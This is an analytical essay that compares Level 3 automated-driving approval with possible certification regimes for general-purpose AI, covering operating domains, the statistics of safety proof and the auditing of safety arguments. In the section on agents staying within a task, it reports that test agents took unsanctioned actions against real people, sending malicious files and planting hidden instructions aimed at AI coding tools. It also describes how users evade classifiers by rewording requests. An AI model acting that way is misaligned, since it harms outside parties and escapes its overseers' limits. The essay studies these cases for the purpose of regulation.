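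BMW followed with Personal Pilot L3, which the KBA also approved. BMW Group's *Level 3 highly automated driving available in the new BMW 7 Series* (2023) announced the system for German customers, for use at up to 60 km/h, and emphasized that it worked in the dark. According to BMWBLOG, it didn't work in roadworks, at toll plazas, in rain or below 3°C.

Mercedes also sold Drive Pilot in the United States, where no federal agency had to approve it. WardsAuto reports that the American version worked only in California and Nevada, and only up to 40 mph (64 km/h).

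China runs its own scheme outside the 1958 Agreement. On 15 December 2025 its industry ministry approved two electric sedans for pilot operation in designated areas of Beijing and Chongqing, according to TechNode's *China grants market access to its first batch of L3 autonomous driving* (2025). Changan's car may drive itself within a single lane in congested traffic, at up to 50 km/h. The other, from BAIC's Arcfox brand, may reach 80 km/h on expressways, according to Just Auto's *Changan hails L3 autonomous driving approval in China*. TechNode describes the Arcfox as designed for highway driving, but Wu (2025), in *China Grants First Open Road Permits to Two L3 Self-Driving EVs*, says that both models can use the function only in congestion and without changing lanes.

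iChongqing notes that these permits go further than China's earlier road tests because the models had to pass official reviews of their safety and technical readiness. But the pilot started small. The Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Issues First Batch of L3 Dedicated License Plates* (2025) reports that the city's first Level 3 plates went to three Arcfox cars, yet it describes the event as a move to official mass production.

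### How much work an assessment takes

In January 2022, the German expert described the time and workload of the first full assessment to the UN working party and answered questions from China and the Netherlands. The session record on GlobalAutoRegs doesn't give the figures, though anyone planning a similar assessment for AI would want to know how many engineers it needs and for how long.

Less than eleven months passed between the regulation's entry into force and the first approval. Mercedes and its testers had probably started earlier, since the text had been settled since June 2020, so the dates give only a rough limit on how long the work took.

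For the 2024 extension, TÜV Rheinland, which was also the technical service for the original approval, examined functional safety (what happens when a component fails), cybersecurity, data protection and the hazards the system might create. Its report to the KBA ran to almost 150 pages, even though it covered one new version of a system the firm had already examined.

That is a substantial amount of work, but small by the car industry's standards. If assessing a frontier model took a comparable effort, cost would hardly be a reason to refuse. A frontier model would be harder to assess, though, because the engineers at TÜV Rheinland had a single driving task to examine and a regulation that specified what to look for.

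In China, the government took a more direct part in the testing. Li (2025) reports in *China approves first Level 3 vehicles* that the ministry said it had organised expert teams to run the tests.

### Why the carmakers gave up

Mercedes and BMW announced in early 2026 that they would drop Level 3 from their ranges. That May, the Wissenschaftliche Dienste attributed the decisions to high system costs and low demand, and found that Level 3 had never reached German roads in significant numbers.

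BMW had charged 6,000 euros for the option since March 2024. According to heise online's *Autonomous Driving*, the company cited limited benefit to customers and a lack of demand when it left the feature out of the revised 7 Series. The system worked only in slow-moving traffic jams, in dry weather that was not too cold, which helps explain the weak demand.

Mercedes had already left Drive Pilot out of its revised S-Class. TechSpot's *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now* treats this as a pause and also cites supplier changes as a cause. In the United States, the company said it had reassessed the regulations and the value to customers. Customers had to buy a car with the right hardware, and InsideEVs reports that they then had to pay $2,500 a year to use the system. WardsAuto describes American certification as a complex problem to be solved state by state.

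Neither company cited crashes or defects as a reason for its withdrawal, so the withdrawals aren't evidence that the KBA approved something dangerous. They do suggest that the systems were hard to sell because of the same restrictions that made it possible to approve them.

Both companies have turned to Level 2+, the industry's term for more capable driver assistance that the driver must constantly supervise. According to S&P Global Mobility (2026), BMW's newer system allows hands-off driving at up to 130 km/h, more than twice the limit of its Level 3 system, at a fraction of the cost. It can also change lanes once the driver confirms the move with a glance. S&P expects Level 2+ to become the mainstream path up to 2030 and Level 3 to remain a niche.

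The cheaper system can do more because a person is responsible for catching its mistakes. If a law required strict approval only for AI agents that work unsupervised, a developer could likewise describe its agent as an assistant whose user checks every step, whether or not users do. Neither the carmakers nor the forecaster make this comparison. A car can monitor whether the driver is looking at the road, but it is much harder to tell whether someone who clicks "approve" has read what they are approving.

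It is less clear how far regulation was to blame. The Wissenschaftliche Dienste report that studies and industry groups cite the lack of internationally harmonised rules and technical standards as the biggest obstacle to Levels 3 and 4, because carmakers can't sell enough cars outside Germany to make the business profitable. Part of the reason is probably that, despite mutual recognition under the 1958 Agreement, each country's traffic law still determines whether the driver may look away from the road.

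The German government has been slow to adjust its account of this. In a June 2026 answer to questions from members of parliament, it still credited the country's carmakers with world-leading motorway pilots (Bundesregierung, *Forschungs-, Technologie- und Transferstand beim autonomen Fahren in Deutschland*, 2026).

### How far a car must drive to prove its safety

Regulation No. 157 requires that the system be no riskier overall than a competent and careful human driver. Fatal crashes are the obvious measure, but they are so rare on motorways that driving a modest distance without one is little evidence that a system meets this standard.

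After *n* kilometres without a fatal crash, the highest fatal crash rate consistent with the record at 95% confidence is about 3/*n* per kilometre. This assumes that fatal crashes happen independently at a constant average rate of *r* per kilometre, so the chance of having none in *n* kilometres is e^(−*rn*). That chance falls below 5% when *rn* exceeds ln 20, which is about 3.

Suppose, for illustration, that human drivers on comparable roads have 1.7 fatal crashes per billion kilometres. A million kilometres without a fatal crash would rule out only rates above 3,000 per billion, nearly 1,800 times the human rate. To lower that limit to 1.7, a fleet would have to drive 3 ÷ 1.7 = 1.76 billion kilometres without a fatal crash.

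The answer depends on the human rate, so the table below gives several. The last column assumes a hypothetical fleet of 10,000 cars, each driven 5,000 km a year with the system on, which is a lot for a feature that works mainly in traffic jams.

| Assumed human rate (fatal crashes per billion km) | Distance needed with none | Time for the invented fleet |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 billion km | 20 years |
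| 1.7 | 1.76 billion km | 35 years |
| 1 | 3 billion km | 60 years |
| 0.34 | 8.8 billion km | 176 years |

The last row is included because the average rate for all motorway driving is too easy a target. That average includes high-speed crashes at night and in bad weather, while the early Level 3 systems drove at up to 60 km/h in dense traffic. If human drivers are five times safer in slow, dense traffic than on motorways generally, a Level 3 car has to match that lower rate, and the distance needed to demonstrate this is five times as long.

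If each of Honda's 100 cars drove 10,000 km a year with the system on, the fleet would take about 1,760 years to reach 1.76 billion kilometres.

A system safer than human drivers could also fail this test. A system as safe as the human average would have three fatal crashes over that distance on average, and a 5% chance of having none. To have an even chance of passing, it would need to be more than four times as safe as the human drivers. One fatal crash wouldn't prove the system unsafe, but it would raise the upper limit from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, and the distance needed to nearly 2.8 billion kilometres.

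Official statistics often count deaths rather than fatal crashes, and one crash can kill several people, so the two rates must be in the same units to be compared. The comparison also needs a rule for which crashes to attribute to the system. If the driver hits a barrier two seconds after the car demands a takeover, the system was arguably no longer in control, but the handover may have caused the crash. Counting only crashes that happen before the handover would leave out the riskiest part of Level 3.

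The approval process doesn't attempt this kind of calculation. Members of parliament asked the German government which scientific measure it considered suitable for comparing autonomous vehicles with human drivers. The government replied that the vehicle must show the required level of safety in each individual test case, under internationally agreed type-approval criteria. The question concerned the more highly automated cars that German law calls autonomous, but the same reasoning fits Level 3. An authority that required statistical proof before sale would never approve any cars, because they can't accumulate the distance until people are driving them.

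Approval is therefore a prediction that has to be checked against experience on the road. The withdrawal of the German systems has made that check much less likely. The federal government's *Bericht über die Ergebnisse der Evaluation der Regelungen zum automatisierten Fahren* evaluated the German rules on automated driving, but it was published in April 2021, eight months before the KBA approved the first car.

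### Three readings of a clean record

The prices of Level 3 systems are easier to find than the distance people have driven with them switched on. The number of equipped cars isn't a good substitute for that distance, because some owners may hardly use the feature. To judge the systems' safety, an outsider would need to know the distance driven under their control and the crashes that happened during that driving or just after a handover.

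If there were no deaths in crashes involving approved Level 3 cars, any or all of three explanations could be true: approval had worked, motorways are an easy place to drive, or the cars had not driven enough in total for a death to be likely.

Low exposure is the most likely explanation for a perfect record. Given the small sales the Wissenschaftliche Dienste describe, it would be surprising if the fleet had covered even a tenth of the distance in the second row of the table. Over so short a distance, one would expect a perfect record from a good system, but also from one several times worse than a human driver.

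There is good evidence that the domain is easy too. According to a road-safety report published by the Deutscher Bundestag, about 58% of Germany's road deaths in 2023 occurred on rural roads and 32% in built-up areas. That leaves roughly a tenth for motorways, although they carry a large share of the traffic. About two-thirds of those killed in built-up areas were pedestrians or cyclists, and Regulation No. 157 bars the system from roads open to them. Any system confined to motorways would therefore look safe compared with the average for all roads, whether or not an authority had examined it.

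Researchers could separate the effect of the system from the effect of the road by comparing Level 3 cars with similar cars driven by humans in the same lanes at the same speeds. They could also count events that are much more common than deaths, such as minor collisions. If human drivers in heavy motorway traffic had one minor collision every million kilometres (again an invented figure), three million kilometres without one would be enough to show that the system matched them. A fleet of 600 cars, each driving 5,000 km a year, would cover that distance in a year. But minor collisions may have different causes from fatal ones, so a system that is excellent at avoiding bumps in a queue could still fail to detect an overturned lorry.

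That leaves the possibility that approval itself made the cars safer. Crash rates alone can't show this, because nobody knows how the same cars would have performed without the examination. Better evidence would be a list of the faults that the technical service found and the manufacturer had to fix, or of the systems that an authority turned down. If an examiner never found any faults, it would be hard to tell whether it had looked for them.

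Figures about the amount of testing are a poor substitute for data on failures. According to Just Auto, Changan says that its tests covered 185 categories of driving scenario, 49% more than the regulations required, and that the car met a complex risk scenario every 38.9 km on average. This suggests that the company tested on demanding routes, but the figures don't include how often the car failed or what happened when it did.

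Regulators seem to regard the procedure as unfinished. A German proposal listed by GlobalAutoRegs would require advance notice to other countries and evidence that the system can follow their traffic rules. In May 2026 Germany and the United Kingdom proposed requiring manufacturers to show at least every three years that their safety management still meets the requirements. Neither proposal implies that an approved car has gone wrong, but Germany, which has more experience of these approvals than any other country, is asking for checks both before an approval and long after it.

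General-purpose AI has nearly the opposite problem with exposure. A popular chatbot might have a billion conversations in days. If none led to a certain kind of disaster, the same arithmetic would put the upper limit at three such disasters per billion conversations. For a service with a billion conversations a day, that still allows three a day. The formula also assumes that the risk stays constant. This is a fair approximation for the same car on the same motorway, but a bad one for an AI system whose developer may replace the model within months and whose users include people deliberately looking for requests that will make it fail.

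## Whether a general-purpose system can be given an operating domain

A car's operating domain defines the conditions examiners have to consider and sets limits that the car can detect while driving. An AI developer could define what examiners have to consider by listing the uses it wants certified. Enforcing those limits is harder, because some mechanism has to detect when a user takes the model outside the listed uses and then stop it without making matters worse.

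### Who sets the limits

Regulation No. 157 restricts the type of road and sets a top speed of 130 km/h. Within those limits, the manufacturer declares a narrower domain. The approval form in the United Nations text has fields for speed, road type, country, environment and road conditions. It also lists the countries for which the manufacturer declares that an assessment has covered the local traffic rules. The regulation doesn't exclude rain or cold weather, so the carmakers themselves set the rain and temperature limits on the German systems.

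A manufacturer that declares a narrow domain has less to prove, because the authority checks for unreasonable risk only within the declared limits. A company that can't show that its sensors work in rain can exclude rain and still get approval, but it then has a less useful product to sell, as BMW found.

A manufacturer may declare a top speed above 60 km/h only if the car can change lanes by itself while coming to a stop in a minimum risk manoeuvre, probably because a car stopped in a lane of fast traffic is in much more danger than one stopped in a jam. A similar rule for AI would let a developer widen a system's domain only after showing that it can still stop safely there.

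### What happens at the limit

The conditions for switching the system on continue to apply while it runs. If one of them is no longer met, the car must generally issue a transition demand at once. The manufacturer must list in advance the types of situation that will trigger a transition demand.

The car must step up its warning within 4 seconds and add something the driver can feel, such as a vibration. If the driver still doesn't respond, the car may begin the minimum risk manoeuvre once 10 seconds have passed since the demand, or sooner if there is a severe failure. The car switches on its hazard lights and slows to a standstill, normally braking no harder than 4 metres per second squared. The system then turns itself off, and the driver can't use it again until the next engine start.

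When a limit is known in advance, such as a motorway exit, the car has to issue a takeover request early enough to stop before reaching it, even if the driver doesn't respond. At 130 km/h, or 36.1 metres per second, a car that holds its speed for 10 seconds after the request covers 361 metres. Braking at 4 metres per second squared takes another 163 metres, so the request has to come at least 524 metres before the exit. At 60 km/h, the distance is about 200 metres.

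The car also checks that the driver is ready. It must detect at least two separate signs of availability, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement, within the last 30 seconds. Otherwise it gives a warning, and if the warning continues for 15 seconds, it issues a transition demand. It also issues a transition demand if the driver leaves the seat for more than a second.

The EU avoids part of this problem in its rules for fully automated vehicles. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) covers vehicles that drive without supervision, including some that a person can also drive. These may switch between manual and automated driving only when stopped, so nobody has to take over a moving car.

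Like these rules for cars, an AI equivalent would need to establish whether the system can detect the limit of its operating domain, whether stopping there is safe, and whether a person is ready to take over.

### How a speed limit becomes a sensor test

The regulation requires the car to be able to stop behind a stationary vehicle from any speed at which the system operates. Because the car must detect the vehicle early enough to brake, the regulation sets a minimum forward detection range for each top speed, based on braking at 5 metres per second squared.

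A car travelling at *v* metres per second and braking at 5 m/s² needs *v*²/(2 × 5) metres to stop. The table compares this distance with the required range, then adds the distance the car covers in the half second before it starts to brake.

| Top speed (km/h) | Required range (m) | Braking distance (m) | Braking distance plus half a second (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 46 | 27.8 | 36.1 |
| 70 | 50 | 37.8 | 47.5 |
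| 80 | 60 | 49.4 | 60.5 |
| 90 | 75 | 62.5 | 75.0 |
| 100 | 90 | 77.2 | 91.0 |
| 110 | 110 | 93.4 | 108.6 |
| 120 | 130 | 111.1 | 127.8 |
| 130 | 150 | 130.4 | 148.5 |

Above 60 km/h, the values in the last column are within 2.5 metres of the required range. At 60 km/h, the required range is about 10 metres longer than the value in the last column. The regulation doesn't state a reaction time for this table, so the half second is an inference from the figures.

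The manufacturer declares a detection range, and the technical service checks on a test track that the car detects a road user at least that far away. In use, the car has to lower its maximum speed when it can't detect road users or brake as well as usual. If fog cuts its detection range to 60 metres, the table allows 80 km/h. If its detection range is 150 metres but a slippery road limits its braking to 3 metres per second squared, the same half-second formula gives a maximum speed of about 103 km/h.

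So a general duty to avoid obstacles becomes a distance an engineer can measure. Something similar is possible for a few AI systems. Suppose a company lets an agent pay invoices of up to £50 each, at most 20 an hour, and an employee reviews the payments every four hours. The agent can lose at most 50 × 20 × 4 = £4,000 between reviews. The time between reviews corresponds to the car's stopping distance, and a company that wants to allow larger payments can review them more often. This works because losses can be added up in pounds and payment software can refuse a transaction, but nobody has a comparable unit for how close a conversation about chemistry has come to being dangerous.

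### Khlaaf's categories, applied to two products

Khlaaf proposes describing an AI system's operating domain under five headings. "Application" is the field of use, such as health or law. "Users and agents" covers everyone involved, including the people whose data the system processes. "Vector" is the route by which harm can arise, such as training data or a user interface. The other two are the protected characteristics of the people affected, such as age or disability, and the assets at stake, which include data, money and computing power.

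To make her headings easier to judge, the table applies them to two invented products that could run on the same general-purpose model. One turns a hospital doctor's dictation into a discharge letter, which the doctor then signs. The other is an office agent with a web browser, an email account and the ability to run code.

| Khlaaf's heading | Discharge-letter tool | Office agent |
|---|---|---|
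| Application | One type of document in one hospital | Whatever the employee asks for |
| Users and agents | Doctors, and patients as subjects | The employee, plus anyone whose email or web page the agent reads |
| Vector | Dictation and patient records going in, a letter coming out | Web pages, attachments, downloaded code, passwords |
| Protected characteristics | Those of the hospital's patients, which it can sample | Those of anyone the work affects |
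| Assets | Patient records | Everything the employee's accounts can reach |

An assessor could use the middle column to decide what to check, such as whether the tool works for patients who speak little English, and the hospital could supply examples. The right-hand column has an entry in every row, but the entries exclude hardly anything. The employer could narrow them by giving the agent fewer accounts or fewer kinds of task, but this would make the agent less useful.

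Khlaaf also asks assessors to specify the role of a human in the loop. She borrows a list of nine roles, including "resilience", "accountability" and "warm body". A Level 3 driver would fit under resilience, since the driver is there to take over when the system can't continue. The doctor who signs the letter corrects errors and accepts responsibility for it. The office worker may be at lunch, so can't be relied on to provide resilience.

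These headings help an assessor look for hazards, but they don't give the system a way to detect that it has left its domain. The letter tool's limits come from the ordinary software around the model. That software accepts dictation from the hospital's system and puts the text in one place. The model might be able to write malicious code, and a doctor could dictate a request for some, but the likely result is an unusable letter that somebody has to delete.

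A product can therefore have an operating domain even if the model inside it is general-purpose. This supports Khlaaf's view that certification should apply to a particular use. Defining a domain this way doesn't help with a model that a developer offers to the public for any purpose, because the domain would be whatever people choose to type.

### Finding the limits from data

Someone has to write down the limits of an operating domain, which is difficult when conditions interact in ways that experts can't list. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center, 2026) proposes deriving the limits from records of past operation, and tests the method on aircraft collision avoidance.

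Each recorded situation becomes a point in a space whose dimensions are quantities such as speed and altitude. A new situation *x* gets a closeness score between 0 and 1 for each recorded point *i*, which the authors write as α*ᵢ*(*x*). They combine the scores as

α(*x*) = 1 − (1 − α₁(*x*)) × (1 − α₂(*x*)) × … × (1 − α*ₙ*(*x*)).

If a situation scores 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3 against three recorded points and almost nothing against the rest, its total is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.86. The situation counts as inside the domain if its total reaches a threshold. To set the threshold, the developers decide what share of legitimate situations they are willing to exclude by mistake, then use records they have held back to find the value that excludes that share.

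Because the score falls gradually, a system could warn its operators before it reaches the limit. A general-purpose AI system would badly need such a warning.

In the aircraft tests, more than 99% of the situations the method accepted were inside the known domain. With the threshold set to exclude 10% of recorded situations, it accepted only 59% of the valid test situations for the vertical part of the system and 46% for the horizontal part. It rejected many valid situations because they were far from any recorded one. These errors are cautious, but they are a significant drawback if each rejection makes the system hand over control.

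Christensen and colleagues warn that their method shows where data are dense, not necessarily where operation is safe. Any dangerous situations in the records that nobody has labelled dangerous stay inside the domain. The researchers also haven't tested how well the method works when conditions in use differ from those in the records.

Applying it to a chatbot would be harder still. Developers can turn a request into a list of numbers, but such a list often has hundreds or thousands of dimensions, while the synthetic tests of this method used between two and twelve. Even in five dimensions, when data were sparse, the shape of the domain depended strongly on the settings. Requests with similar wording can also have very different purposes. A question about which household chemicals are dangerous to mix could come from a worried parent or from a poisoner. The records may well include the parent's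 question, in which case the poisoner's could also be counted as inside the domain.

### Five ways to limit an AI system

AI developers already have several ways to restrict what a system does, but some would serve much better than others as an operating domain.

Usage terms are the weakest way to give a general-purpose system an operating domain. A contract can forbid a customer to use a model for medical advice, but the model cannot detect a breach. The developer may find out and close the account only after people have received the advice. Nobody was standing by to take over from the model. The equivalent for a car would be to print "motorways only" in the manual, whereas Regulation No. 157 requires that the system not switch on anywhere else.

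An input classifier is a separate program that scores each request and blocks those that look forbidden. It can detect requests outside the operating domain, but it makes mistakes in both directions. Suppose 100 out of a million daily requests are harmful, and a classifier blocks 99% of those and 0.5% of the rest. It stops 99 harmful requests and about 5,000 harmless ones, or roughly 50 harmless requests for each harmful one. People can also keep rewording a request until it gets through. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, at least one of 100 attempts would succeed 63% of the time. Banning people who keep trying helps, provided that they can't easily open new accounts.

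Stopping is usually safe in a chat, since the user just doesn't get an answer. A person is present too, but may be the one trying to get past the limit. This is very different from driving, where people rarely try to deceive the car about what kind of road it is on. Carmakers do have to guard against foreseeable misuse and tampering, but a car usually leaves its domain because of weather or geography.

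Tool permissions come closer to the car's operating domain. If an agent has permission to read only one folder, the operating system blocks every attempt to open another, whatever prompted it. Detecting this limit requires no understanding of what the agent is doing. But permissions don't control what an agent uses its access for, so an agent allowed to send email can send fraudulent email.

Stopping can also do harm, because a refused action may leave a job half done. An agent might have cancelled a customer's old insurance policy, for example, and then be unable to buy the new one. Standing still is a reasonable last resort for a car on most roads, but no equivalent suits every task an agent might have. Software engineers can partly solve this by grouping database changes so that either all of them take effect or none do, or by working on a copy and leaving the original untouched. A certification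 scheme could allow unattended work only where the agent's steps can be undone, and require a person's consent before a step that can't be, such as sending a payment. The request for consent would resemble a Level 3 car's demand that the driver take over before a motorway exit, because the developer knows in advance where it will come.

It is less clear that the person would be ready to take over. A driver who looks up from a film can see the road, and the regulation is based on the assumption that 10 seconds will often be enough. An employee who returns to an agent after an hour may need most of another hour to understand what it has done.

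Isolation puts the agent on a computer with no connection to anything that matters. This is the easiest limit to defend because it doesn't depend on the agent's judgement, the operator can switch everything off at any moment, and nobody has to take over in a hurry. But an isolated agent can't book a flight or answer a customer. Isolation also doesn't contain the agent's output once someone uses it. If a company installs faulty code that the agent wrote, the fault is then in the company's systems.

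Staged access means releasing a system to selected customers first, as OpenAI did in June 2026. It limits who uses the system but not what the system does for them. It is still useful against deliberate misuse, because a developer can choose customers who are unlikely to attempt it. A developer can check identities fairly easily and can withdraw access, though customers who rely on the system then have to manage without it.

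Of these five, only permissions and isolation set limits that hold even if the model misjudges its situation. Similarly, a Mercedes can physically drive down a village street, but its Level 3 system stays on the motorway because location and speed are easy to measure. An AI system's excess capability would matter less if its limits were equally easy to measure.

### How well agents stay within a task

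There is some direct evidence of what happens when staying within a task's limit depends mostly on understanding it. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, ran AI agents through a cybersecurity challenge 122 times. In 10 of those runs (about 8%), an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people or organisations. The institute counted 19 such actions, declared a security incident, and says it contained the activity within roughly an hour of discovering it.

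Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that the runs involved seven models. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run, so the remaining five models took none. Agents sent malicious files to real people and planted hidden instructions meant to manipulate AI coding systems. Some left behind accounts and materials that later agents could reuse. The overall 8% rate is an average over very different models, so it probably understates the rate for Mythos 5.

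One can't infer from these runs that an office agent would go out of scope 8% of the time. The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and turned off the developers' cyber safety filters, and a hacking challenge encourages aggressive behaviour more than drafting a letter does. According to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*, neither Mythos 5 nor GPT-5.6 Sol was commercially available in the configuration tested, and the institute asked people to interpret the incident "with caution and nuance".

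However, no agent broke out of the institute's sandboxes, the closed environments in which it runs tests. The agents went wrong only in ways the sandboxes' technical limits allowed. This is a reason to define an agent's domain through its permissions and to use instructions about scope as a supplement. It doesn't prove that permissions are enough, because one test without an escape is weak evidence about more capable models. The runs also don't show whether the filters would have prevented the actions.

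The agents had nothing comparable to a transition demand either. A Level 3 car alerts its driver to take over when it approaches its limit, whereas the institute had to find out for itself what its agents had done. An hour is a quick response for an office, but a car at 130 km/h would travel 130 kilometres in that time.

### Limiting numbers instead of uses

A regulator that can't define a safe use for a system could instead limit how many copies are in service. The EU has restricted both the uses and the numbers of fully automated vehicles. Its 2022 regulation allows them only to carry passengers or goods within a predefined area, travel a predefined route between fixed points, or park themselves in a predefined parking facility. Whole vehicles could initially be approved only under the EU's small-series scheme. According to draft text on Europalov, a Norwegian site that follows EU law,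 the scheme's exemptions apply only to vehicle types with no more than 1,500 registrations a year across the Union.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended those rules in March 2026. As Connected Automated Driving's *New EU rules pave the way for large-scale deployment* (2026) explains, the change removes the limit on vehicle numbers for automated valet parking, where the car parks itself after the driver gets out. According to the text on Europalov, valet parking came first because manufacturers already had systems ready for large-scale production, and newer UN rules on steering and braking let such cars meet the ordinary approval requirements. It is probably also the easiest of the three uses to make safe, since the car moves slowly in a known building and can usually just stop.

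Capping the number of cars limits harm because each car can do only limited damage. If each car has about the same chance of a serious crash in a year, 1,500 cars will have about a hundredth as many crashes as 150,000. Some AI harms also grow with the number of users. If a chatbot gives bad tax advice to one user in a thousand, limiting the number of users limits how many people get bad advice.

The worst dangers that supporters of licensing worry about don't grow in proportion to the number of customers, because one customer could start a disease outbreak and one agent could break into a power company. A cap makes such an event less likely, especially if the developer chooses its customers carefully, but no less severe. An AI cap would also have to apply to running copies or computing power instead of customers, since one customer can run thousands of copies of an agent at once.

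A small, capped trial also reveals little about rare harms. If 1,500 people use a system for a year without a certain type of disaster, the 3/*n* rule for clean records gives an upper limit of 3 ÷ 1,500, or one disaster per 500 users a year. At that limit, 100 million users would have 200,000 disasters a year. Such a trial is good for finding common faults and seeing how people use a system, which developers often fail to predict.

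### Opening one domain at a time

A supporter of operating domains can accept most of these difficulties and reply that nobody has to define everything at once. The UN first regulated automated driving in traffic jams, and its June 2026 regulation covers automated driving in cars, buses, goods vehicles and some light vehicles, according to GlobalAutoRegs. An AI authority could likewise start by certifying systems for discharge letters, then allow letters that recommend treatment, and add legal or financial work once it had some experience. Each step would produce evidence for the next, and the authority could refuse to go further.

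This reply works well when the harm comes from the use. It fits the narrow products that Khlaaf has in mind, and it doesn't require anyone to predict every use of a model. But extending approval to new uses is harder than the car example suggests. When the UN raised the speed limit, it could reuse most of what it knew, because braking distance follows from the same equation at 130 km/h as at 60 km/h. Years of safe discharge letters would be little evidence that the same model gives sound advice on a divorce.

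It could also be slow. In 2022, the Commission planned to adopt requirements for unlimited production of fully automated vehicles by July 2024. It lifted the limit for one use out of three in March 2026, about three and a half years after the original regulation. Khlaaf lists 17 fields of application for AI, and an authority that opened them one at a time at that pace would need about 60 years. It could work on several at once and leave low-risk uses alone. But a developer whose model can already do all 17 would lose money every month it waited, and would press for broad categories such as "office work", which exclude very little.

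The more serious problem is that models don't gain capabilities one domain at a time. Training a model to program well may also make it good at breaking into computers, regardless of which uses the authority has approved. Limits on approved products also wouldn't restrain someone who steals the model, so the authority would still need a test of the model itself, like Amodei's.

Experiments could settle much of this question. A developer could declare a domain for a product and let outsiders try to take it beyond the limits, some by drifting off the subject as ordinary users do and others by attacking it deliberately. The testers would record how often the system detected the limit, how quickly it stopped, and what state it left the work in. If the system caught all of 30,000 realistic accidental departures, its miss rate for them would probably be below 1 in 10,000. The miss rate for deliberate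 attacks isn't constant, because attackers learn from each other, so the case for the limit would have to rest on permissions or isolation instead.

The most useful experiment for agents would give the same models the same tasks twice, once with the scope defined only by instructions and once with it enforced by permissions. The testers would count actions outside the scope and measure how much useful work the agents finished. If tightly restricted agents did nearly as much work as unrestricted ones, an operating domain for agents would be practical, and a regulator could reasonably require one. If agents were useful only with open internet access and their owners' passwords, developers would have a strong commercial reason to declare domains so wide that an examiner could learn almost nothing from them.

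## Whether a safety argument for general-purpose AI can be audited

In Level 3 approval, the manufacturer's written argument covers the situations that tests can't, and the approval authority audits it under Annex 4 of Regulation No. 157. An AI developer can write a similar argument, and OpenAI began doing so for its own training runs in 2026. It is harder to give an auditor a way to tell if the argument is wrong.

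### What the manufacturer has to write down

The argument centres on the safety concept, which has to cover both functional and operational safety. In the regulation, functional safety means protection against faults, such as a dead sensor or a crashed control unit. Operational safety means protection against harm the system can do with every part working, for example when a camera overlooks a grey lorry in fog or a driver misuses the feature in a foreseeable way. Most worries about AI concern operational safety, since a model that gives dangerous advice usually does so without any component failing.

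The United Nations text divides the documents into three parts. A brief information document accompanies the application and becomes part of the approval. A formal package describes the system in enough detail for the authority to check it, and must remain available for at least ten years after production ends. The manufacturer keeps the detailed hazard analysis, which is confidential, but the authority can inspect it, for example at the company's engineering offices.

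Letting only a few people see the safety analysis would suit AI developers well. They have trade secrets to protect, and a detailed account of how testers got a model to help with a weapon would be dangerous to circulate. But the public would have to trust the people who saw the analysis.

The formal package must list every input the system senses, with its working range and its effect on the car's behaviour, and every output the system controls. A chatbot's input is anything a person can type, so the list would have one entry and be useless to an auditor. An agent's outputs are easier to list, because they depend on which folders it can change and which accounts it can pay from.

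The manufacturer must also declare any automated driving functions that are in the car but switched off. A carmaker knows about these because its engineers put them there. An AI developer can't compile a similar list from its design records, because a model picks up abilities in training that nobody specified. The developer has to discover them by testing.

The manufacturer affirms that the system is free from unreasonable risks. Approval means the authority finds the remaining risk acceptable for the vehicle to enter service, but the manufacturer stays responsible for safety over the system's lifetime. A legislature could copy this division of responsibility for AI without solving any technical problem.

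### From hazard to design and back

Annex 4 requires the manufacturer to analyse hazards in both directions, from the possible hazard to the design and from the design to possible hazards. Suppose the hazard is hitting a lorry stopped in the car's lane. Engineers working from the hazard to the design look for causes. The sensors might miss the lorry, the software might mistake it for a sign above the road, or the brake command might not arrive. Each cause needs a design measure, such as a second type of sensor.

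Engineers working upwards start with one part, such as the forward camera, and consider what happens when low sun dazzles it. The system might recognise the lorry half a second late. At 130 km/h the car covers 18 metres in that time, so the design might have to reduce speed whenever the camera is dazzled. Working upwards can reveal hazards missing from the original list.

The authority spot-checks selected hazards rather than repeating the whole analysis. It checks whether the argument is understandable and logical, and whether the manufacturer has built the measures into the system. For the dazzled camera, an assessor might ask where the software lowers the speed, then feed the car a false camera signal on a test track. The authority must simulate an internal fault in at least one unit.

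Spot checks are better at exposing careless work than at finding a single bad mistake. If a manufacturer has analysed 200 hazards and got 10 wrong, an assessor who picks 20 at random has about a 66% chance of picking at least one wrong analysis. If only one analysis is wrong, the chance is 10%. Assessors can improve these odds by choosing the hazards that look most serious. For AI, however, people mostly fear a few very severe outcomes, so one wrong analysis could matter more than all the rest.

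Annex 4 also excludes tests of several simultaneous failures. This is reasonable for parts that fail at random, because two rarely fail together. But people deliberately try to make AI safeguards fail together. Three filters that each miss one attack in 10 would together miss one in 1,000 if their failures were independent. If the same disguised requests get past all three, they could together miss as many as one in 10. An auditor of AI safeguards would therefore have to test combinations of failures that a car examiner can ignore.

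The authority also audits the manufacturer's safety management system, which is the set of processes for designing, testing and correcting the driving system over its lifetime. The manufacturer must show that it conducts regular independent internal audits and that its suppliers manage safety properly. This audit of processes would transfer to AI most easily, because an auditor doesn't need to understand a neural network to establish whether its developer investigated an alarming test result. But a company can follow a good process and still build something dangerous, so Annex 4 also requires evidence about the vehicle.

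That evidence must show that the system does not increase risk compared with manually driven vehicles, either overall or in any safety-relevant scenario. Suppose that human drivers on a stretch of road injure eight car occupants and two motorcyclists a year, and that a fleet of automated cars would injure three occupants and four motorcyclists. Total injuries would fall from 10 to seven, but injuries to motorcyclists would double, so the system would fail the scenario requirement. An AI audit would need a similar rule, since a medical model could perform better than doctors on average and still perform worse for children.

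### The competent and careful driver

All of this depends on how Regulation No. 157 defines unreasonable risk, which is by comparison with a competent and careful driver. This is stricter than a comparison with the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk or looking at a phone.

Annex 3 is guidance that quantifies what a careful driver could avoid in three situations: another car cuts in, the car ahead swerves out to reveal an obstacle, or the car ahead brakes suddenly. A collision counts as preventable if a simulated competent driver could avoid it. The annex offers two models of this driver, one of which reacts in 0.75 seconds and brakes at up to 6 metres per second squared.

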